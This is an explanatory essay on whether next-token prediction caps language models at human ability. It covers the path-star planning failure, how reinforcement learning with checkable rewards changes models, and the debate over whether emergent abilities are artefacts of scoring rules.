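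This result is a strong answer to the claim that a next-token predictor must go wrong after a few words. However, the tests cover only k tokens that follow genuine text, so the guarantee does not extend to a whole book that a model writes on its own, unless k is as large as the number of tokens in the book. Cao and Vempala also prove the result for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. The number of computing steps in their construction may grow exponentially with k, which is why the theorem does not conflict with the difficulty of factoring.

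Even a model that passes every test of whether it matches its training text makes mistakes about as often as the text does, unless something such as a lower sampling temperature makes its output differ from the text.

### A puzzle on which training fails

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle on which training fails to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider LeCun's argument incomplete, because a model that usually predicts the next token well could still succeed if a program checked its work and backtracked. So they wanted a case in which the model never learns to predict the right token at all.

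In the path-star task, several arms of equal length lead away from a central point. Suppose one arm runs 7, 3, 8, 5 and another runs 7, 1, 9, 4. The network receives all the links in shuffled order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 4, and has to write the path 7, 1, 9, 4. A person can solve this by working backwards, since only 9 leads to 4 and only 1 leads to 9. The only decision is at the first step, where the network must choose 1 over 3.

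During training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 9, it already has 7 and 1, so it need only look up the link that starts at 1. Networks quickly learn this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network uses the shortcut for the later tokens, it can learn to search only from predicting the first step. That step provides little guidance, because the network must combine several operations correctly before its guess becomes any better than chance. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five stages, it would face 100,000 combinations, and getting four stages right would not improve its guess.

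On test puzzles with d arms, the networks found the right path about one time in d, the rate for guessing, even though they had reached perfect accuracy on as many as 200,000 training examples of exactly the same kind. Both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed this way. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Networks of the same design learned the task when the experimenters had them write the path in reverse.

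On a star with few arms, a checking program could make up for the network's failure by trying each arm in turn. But if the path forked in two at each of 30 steps, the program would have about a billion routes to try.

Later work replicated the failure but found it easy to repair. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) hid some of the earlier answer tokens during training, so that the network could not always look up the next link. The network then learned to solve small puzzles through ordinary next-token training, although it succeeded less often as the arms grew longer and more numerous. Frydenlund argues that the original set-up gives the network too much help, which keeps it from learning the search in smaller parts.

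Another repair is to train the network to predict more than one token ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on stars with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training however much data was used, but reached 100% when the network predicted just one further token. On a logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven tokens at a time. The same change raised accuracy on an arithmetic game only from 60% to 65%. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) analysed networks' internal states and found that how far ahead they plan depends mainly on the task and only weakly on whether they are trained to predict one token or several.

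The path-star task therefore shows that next-token training can miss a simple solution that the network can represent. It is weak evidence for a general ceiling, because small changes to the training remove the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a similar shortcut would spoil story plots, where an author must settle the backstory before writing the opening conflict, but they did not test this.

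### Planning without writing anything down

A model that has to choose the first step of a path immediately must do all its planning in one pass through the network. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star puzzles to measure how many steps models can plan this way. They asked only for the first step and gave feedback only on that step. They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth, so it could not build up from easy puzzles to hard ones.

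A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead, which contradicts the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, reached only five steps after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. With its written reasoning switched off, it reached five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. Larger models did much better with more arms than with longer ones.

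The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shallower puzzles could apply what they had learned to puzzles of up to eight steps. In earlier work that trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles, even small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the deepest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

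Another measurement suggests faster progress. In December 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the time horizon of models that write down no reasoning, in work carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular). A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On easy mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, it would reach about nine minutes a year later. The human times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them instead of timing people.

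The two results are compatible. A problem that takes a person several minutes may take a model only a few consecutive steps if it recalls a useful theorem and does the arithmetic immediately. Recall doesn't help with the star puzzles, because their points are arbitrary numbers. So a model can have much broader knowledge than people and still be unable to follow a short chain of unfamiliar steps without writing them out.

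Much of what might take a predictor beyond pooled human knowledge therefore depends on reasoning it writes down. Human text supplies only some of this reasoning, because people usually publish conclusions and leave out most of the steps and false starts. Developers can fill the gap with worked examples of their own or with reinforcement learning.

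## Are today's systems still next-token predictors?

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe how a model produces text, how it first learned, or what training has fitted its present parameters to do. The first description is still accurate, since models produce text one token at a time. The second is true but leaves out everything developers did afterwards. The third holds only for base models. Pretraining fits the parameters to text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning then moves them toward whatever earns more reward, even if the model gets worse at predicting human text.

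The argument that imitation limits a system to human ability depends on the system being trained only on human text, but finished systems are no longer trained that way.

### Is everything else an extra layer?

The journalist Kelsey Piper explained in the magazine The Argument that developers also train models with fine-tuning and human feedback, so the models are more than next-token predictors. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that commenters accepted this but objected that these are extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

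Some figures support the commenters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), only 3.75% of the computation used in its pretraining. But the computation used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly, rising more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

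Alexander replies that the objection rests on a confusion between levels of description. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum isn't guessing a teacher's words. Alexander's best example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. They found that Claude represents its position in the line along a helix in six dimensions and compares it with the line's length by what amounts to a rotation. They found no table of which tokens tend to follow which.

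This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the word "predictor" that a model cannot reason. But it would apply equally well to a base model with no later training, so it doesn't show how much that training contributes. Even if the commenters are right that a model's abilities come from prediction, they could still be wrong to conclude that those abilities are shallow.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

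In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions, say 16, to a mathematics problem with a known answer. Each solution has a chain of thought and a final answer. A program gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For code, the program runs tests instead.) If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Many versions then divide these differences by the standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

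The training program now adjusts the parameters so that tokens in right solutions become more probable and tokens in wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It limits how much a single update can change the model, then repeats the process on new problems, using solutions from the updated model.

Nothing in this procedure compares the solutions with anything a person wrote. Pretraining minimises the loss on human text, whereas reinforcement learning maximises

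J = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a problem, y is the model's own answer, and r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If people solve a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, a perfect imitation of them scores 0.6. Pretraining has nothing left to improve at that point, but reinforcement learning continues to push toward 1. It rewards a correct solution in a style no person has ever used just as much as one from a textbook.

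Reinforcement learning still uses the mathematics of next-token prediction, but in a different role. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as guess-and-check. The model trains to predict the next token of its own guesses, and guesses that earned a higher reward count for more.

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs both a checker and some initial successes. If all 16 solutions are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 16 about 98% of the time. The game-playing program AlphaZero could start from random play because even a game between two very weak players usually has a winner. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so developers start from a pretrained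 model.

### How rewards amplify rare worked solutions

Tsilivis and colleagues studied what reinforcement learning adds in a case simple enough to analyse exactly. The task is to find the parity of a string of, say, 50 bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. Every training example includes the string and the answer. A fraction p of the examples also include the running parity after each bit, which makes every step trivial.

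Parity is extremely hard for networks to learn in one step, but they learn the worked solutions quickly. After pretraining, the model writes a worked solution with probability p and gets the answer right. Otherwise it answers immediately and is right half the time by chance. With p = 0.25, its accuracy when sampling is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

If the program always picks the most probable token, accuracy falls to 50%. Worked solutions, which make up a share p of the examples, start by repeating the first bit. Half of the short answers happen to start with the same bit, and these make up a share (1 − p)/2. After that first token, the model continues with the working only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, so p must exceed 1/3. At p = 0.25 it stops after one token. In the experiments, models trained on too few worked solutions were still guessing after about 12.8 million examples.

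Now suppose the model trains only on its own correct answers. This keeps all the worked solutions but only half of the short answers. The share of worked solutions rises from 25% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 40%, which is above the threshold of one third. Each round doubles the odds of a worked solution, so a share that started at 1% would pass the threshold in the sixth round. In experiments with 50 bits, accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost as soon as reinforcement learning began, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

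The same thing happened when Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks to multiply five-digit numbers, with worked solutions in a quarter of the examples. When the networks always chose the most probable token, their accuracy was near zero after pretraining and rose rapidly under reinforcement learning. But with seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of examples, none of three networks learned the method during pretraining, and reinforcement learning did not fix this.

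These results explain how a small amount of careful reasoning on the internet could become a model's normal way of working. They don't show that reinforcement learning can find a method missing from the data, because the researchers put the method there. A more suggestive test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics. Only 5% of its fine-tuning examples showed the working. Reinforcement learning soon made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned on full solutions, and then more accurate, with answers unlike its fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues think the later gains probably draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

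### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has more reliably. They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

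and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Both scores are now 60%. The trained model is twelve times as good on the first attempt, yet there are 40 problems that it can no longer solve and the base model could.

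Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

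The base models might have been guessing, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25. The base models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, stayed within the limits of the base model.

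Several newer results support them. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require using tools over many turns, a skill people might expect only post-training to supply. The base models were given a simple prompt and a lenient program for reading their commands. On a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model solved on every attempt from 0% to 26%. However, Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' written reasoning for the main comparison, which removes much of what reinforcement learning teaches.

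Reinforcement learning can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that longer training has this effect. In the paper's own runs, pass@1 most often rose while pass@1024 fell. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

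Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers, so a missing strategy may not be new.

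Chess makes it easier to see what training changed, since researchers can measure the probability a network gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained networks on human games, fine-tuned them to write out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, this last stage mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the network already ranked highest. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already ranked highest. The networks came to consider more alternatives at each point without looking further ahead.

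This disagreement is partly about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning can never produce anything that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues grant that random typing would solve any problem given enough attempts, which is why they stop at about a thousand. Beyond some number of attempts, a difference in probability is in practice a difference in ability. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will find the proof 35% of the time, even though it has only become more reliable at steps the base model could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that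 training on a suitable sequence of problems takes models beyond the abilities of their base models.

The base model still has to supply the reasoning steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that basic retrieval and reasoning skills are hard to add after pretraining, and that fine-tuning a whole model adds them only if it lasts about as long as pretraining did. But the experiments that support Yue and colleagues used fairly small open models, most of them with short training runs, so they can't show what much longer training does to the largest systems. Some of those systems produced proofs in 2026 that no person had found.

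### How predictable are the gains?

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, it reaches 0.4 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

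For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. But the ceiling depended on the details of the method. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Developers can therefore use the curve to forecast what more of the same training will do, but they have to fit it again when they change the method in a way that affects the results.

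The forecast also concerns problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng and colleagues tested the curves on other subjects by fitting them to the first 200 training steps and extending them to 350. The predictions were reliable for mathematics, the main training subject, but less so for programming and planning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning on a commercial model, including on tasks outside the training set, but it is a product announcement and gives few details.

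Pretraining loss helps predict how well the finished model performs. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that networks with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest amount of computation and 0.99 at the highest, where 1 means that one ranking fully determines the other. Networks that had trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

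A base model's potential as a programming agent is harder to judge, because most base models cannot operate the tools. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, therefore used records of stronger agents completing the same kind of task. They replayed each record to find the edit that first made the software pass its tests, and measured the probability a base model assigned to that edit, given everything before it. This measure ranked ten base models almost exactly as their post-trained versions ranked on a standard benchmark of software repairs, with a correlation of 0.96. HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.39, so among these ten, models that scored higher on it tended to rank lower on the repair benchmark after post-training.

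The method of Yu and colleagues ranks existing models but does not predict a future model's score. It also requires a record of another agent succeeding, so nobody can use it for a task that no system has completed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does forecast scores. It gives small models part of the solution, so that even weak ones score above zero, and then extrapolates to how larger models will score without hints. Across pretrained and post-trained models, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

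### Which premises now need reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not affect the premise that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability, because that premise is about the training task. In mathematics and programming, rewarding correct answers can make a system better than the people it first imitated, so the wider argument depends less on the premise. The premise matters more in subjects such as history or political judgement, where no program can check the answer and human raters can reward only what they recognise as good.

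The argument now depends on both prediction and reinforcement learning for its premises that real networks pass human level and that their abilities carry over into finished systems. Pretraining has to make the right steps likely enough to appear in a sample, and reinforcement learning can then make them reliable enough to combine into long solutions.

Forecasters now need to know the curve for reinforcement learning, the choice of training problems and the details of the method, as well as the power law for pretraining loss. Some of these are easy to measure once a run has begun. Before then, outsiders usually don't know them, and the developers may not have chosen them yet.

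## Why can smooth improvement in prediction look like a sudden new ability?

Forecasters had trouble predicting what language models could do well before reinforcement learning became important. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers could predict a model's loss closely and still be surprised by its abilities. The jump in three-digit addition was one of their examples. Another came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

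Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so performance on one task can change quickly without changing the loss much. But this doesn't explain why a score would stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply.

### The abilities that started the debate

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* named these surprises "emergent abilities" and collected many examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) counts 137 in total. Typically, the score stays close to chance as models grow and then rises far above it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. Some techniques followed the same pattern. For example, asking for a chain of thought did not help until models had around 100 billion parameters.

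The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such a graph can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or the use of next-token prediction might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with much the same design.

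The size at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and current models can do most of the tasks easily. The examples still matter because the argument that nobody can forecast the abilities of larger models relies on them.

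### Thirty tokens, all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability pᴸ, which is the formula LeCun used to argue that long answers tend to go wrong. For a 30-token answer, this gives the following figures:

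| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all 30 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

A model whose accuracy per token improves from 80% to 90% makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by only 4 points. Going from 95% to 99% removes just over one mistake per answer and adds 53 points. If accuracy per token rises gradually with size, as the power law for loss suggests, the all-or-nothing score will stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb quickly.

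Short tests and large gaps between model sizes make the improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability altogether. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their experiments, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest. Any improvement between those two sizes appears on a graph as a single jump.

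Multiple-choice questions can produce the same effect even when the answer is a single token, because the model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 45% on every question. Its accuracy stays at zero if one wrong answer always remains slightly more probable. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a cutoff can jump from 0 to 1 however small the steps in the underlying quantity, so a jump in such a score is no evidence of a jump in the model.

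### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They predicted that the jumps would disappear if they rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them. They also predicted that even the small models would score above chance if tested on many more questions, and that accuracy would fall by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer. All three predictions came true, at least approximately.

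Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the abilities were really abrupt, the jumps should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. They appeared under at most 5 of the 39 rules in use. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% came from two rules. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice answer only if it was the model's top choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

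The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the two rules scored most of the tasks and so would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of rule made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several rules, so jumps could easily have appeared under the others. Berti and colleagues also object to the measure behind the figure of 5 rules. It divides the total rise in a score by the typical change from one model to the next, and the result had to exceed 100 to count as a jump. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. The objection is fair, but the hand-compiled list did not use this measure and also contained jumps under only four rules.

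In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps on purpose by changing how they scored networks that process images, in which nobody had reported sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they earned credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

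Together, the tests are strong evidence that scoring rules can create jumps and that they created many of the published ones. But Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible in language models.

### Continuous, steep or foreseeable?

People who argue about these graphs often have different questions in mind. One is whether the curve is continuous, meaning that a small enough increase in model size always brings only a small increase in the score. Another is whether it is steep, meaning that a moderate increase in size brings a large increase in the score. A third is whether someone who had only the smaller models could have predicted what the larger one would do.

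The metric objection is mainly about whether abilities improve continuously. Where it applies, the model improves gradually, and nothing inside it need have changed suddenly. This weakens the premise that abilities arrive without any sign in smaller models, because measuring accuracy per token or asking enough test questions would have revealed the signs.

The curve for exact answers is steep, and for many purposes people need exact answers. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls accuracy "often the right final metric", although a poor one for detecting hidden progress. Partial credit can also be misleading. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.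 A model with 80% accuracy per token will rarely get a whole 30-token answer right, while one with 99% usually will, so only the second is much use to someone who needs sums done correctly.

The scoring rule also explains less of the steepness when answers are short. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored under 1%, then 8%, then 80% as its size increased. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. The first increase looks much more gradual this way, but the model still went from getting most digits wrong to getting nearly all of them right when its size increased 13-fold. This calculation is rough because errors in addition are not independent and GPT-3's tokens do not always correspond to single digits.

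### A smoother curve is not yet a forecast

The objection helps least with the question that matters most for the wider argument, which is whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Schaeffer made a bolder claim in public than in the paper. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The three tests don't establish this, because they took jumps that people already knew about and found a measure that smoothed them out, whereas a forecaster has to choose the measure before the larger model exists.

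Wei and colleagues had already done something similar for six of their BIG-Bench tasks. They plotted the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. They concluded that accuracy had hidden some progress, but they still couldn't tell from the loss curves at what size accuracy would rise sharply.

To forecast a score from a smooth curve, developers have to extend the curve to a larger model and then convert the result into the score they care about. The second step magnifies any mistake in the first. If they expect 97% accuracy per token and the model reaches 99%, they will predict that 40% of 30-token answers will be right, when the true figure is 74%. Longer tasks require more exact forecasts. For 300-token answers, raising accuracy per token from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of right answers from 5% to 74%.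 The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so if they cluster, it gives the wrong success rate even when the accuracy per token is right. Researchers have since developed methods for predicting scores before training, with mixed results.

Forecasters also have to choose which tasks to watch. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, with about 40 possible scoring rules and 10 families of models, which makes some 88,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that with so many graphs, a few are likely to contain a jump by chance. Forecasters would need to extrapolate an enormous number of curves to be reasonably sure of missing nothing, and they could still miss any ability that nobody had written a test for.

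### Thresholds in the loss

The strongest evidence against the metric objection comes from plotting scores against loss instead of model size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained about 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

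On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks using the probability the model gave to the right option, which has no cutoff, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which measures the error in the model's probabilities, improved a little before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve to that level just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without knowing any more about the subject.

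Berti and colleagues describe the rise after the threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs", so the curve bends rather than jumps. This case shows why the three questions need separate answers. The curve is continuous and not especially steep, but someone who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen a flat line, even with a smooth measure, and had no reason to expect it to turn upward at that point.

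Once developers know the threshold, they can use the scaling law to calculate how large a model must be to cross it. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.2, the floor of the loss is 1.7, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. If each tenfold increase in size removes a third of the excess above the floor, the loss will reach the threshold at about 7 billion parameters. Finding the threshold is hard when no model has yet shown the ability.

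The experiment has several limits. Du and colleagues used the smooth measures only on the two exam benchmarks, so the metric objection could still explain the threshold on the word problems, which they scored by exact answers. The value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities. On the exams, part of what the models learned at the threshold may have been how to answer a multiple-choice question at all, though this would not explain why the word problems had the same threshold.

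### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Wei and colleagues found a few tasks on which scores rose sharply even with partial credit, including questions about the periodic table, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet and translation from French to English. The translation result is weaker evidence of a sudden new ability than it seems, because BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, is harsh even though it gives partial credit. It gives credit for matching runs of up to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four.

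A better example, also in the survey by Berti and colleagues, is a 2025 experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss itself, so a scoring rule can't have created them.

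Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, because developers usually train only one model of each size, starting from random parameter values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of different random starts, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that had learned to handle the longer numbers and another that had mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, apart from one sharp step when the networks first became large enough to learn the method.

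Suppose that 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks just like an emergent ability. There is a 28% chance that both fail, an 18% chance that both succeed, and a 12% chance that only the smaller one succeeds.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cutoff. The groups remained. They also found two groups when they erased the top part of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text that included some exam questions. Only one group had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model three times as large learned the format every time. These models are small, and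 nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see whether its abilities also depend on luck. If they do, developers could at best forecast the probability that their one training run will produce a given ability.

### Where the debate stands

Recent reviews mostly accept that the scoring rule explains some of the published jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes this view, as do Berti and colleagues, who are more critical of the mirage paper. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends testing models of several sizes and random starts on the same prompts, comparing smooth and all-or-nothing scores, and examining what the network computes.

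According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of more than 5,000 openly available models on twelve benchmarks and found that the average curves were continuous. Some curves went down as well as up, and gains became hard to predict beyond a certain size. But averaging over so many different models would hide jumps that happened at different sizes in different families. The study is therefore good evidence that there is no universal size at which an ability appears, but we can infer little from it about any particular series of models.

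In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell apply the standards of complexity science, where emergence means that a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour. On this view, researchers have to find the mechanism inside the network, because neither smooth nor abrupt scores can show whether an ability is emergent. Berti and colleagues report that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities in this way.

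*Understanding AI from the Inside* considers it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Some of the best evidence comes from following a single model through training, because researchers can measure it as often as they like instead of comparing a few models of very different sizes.

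## Are some abilities learned suddenly?

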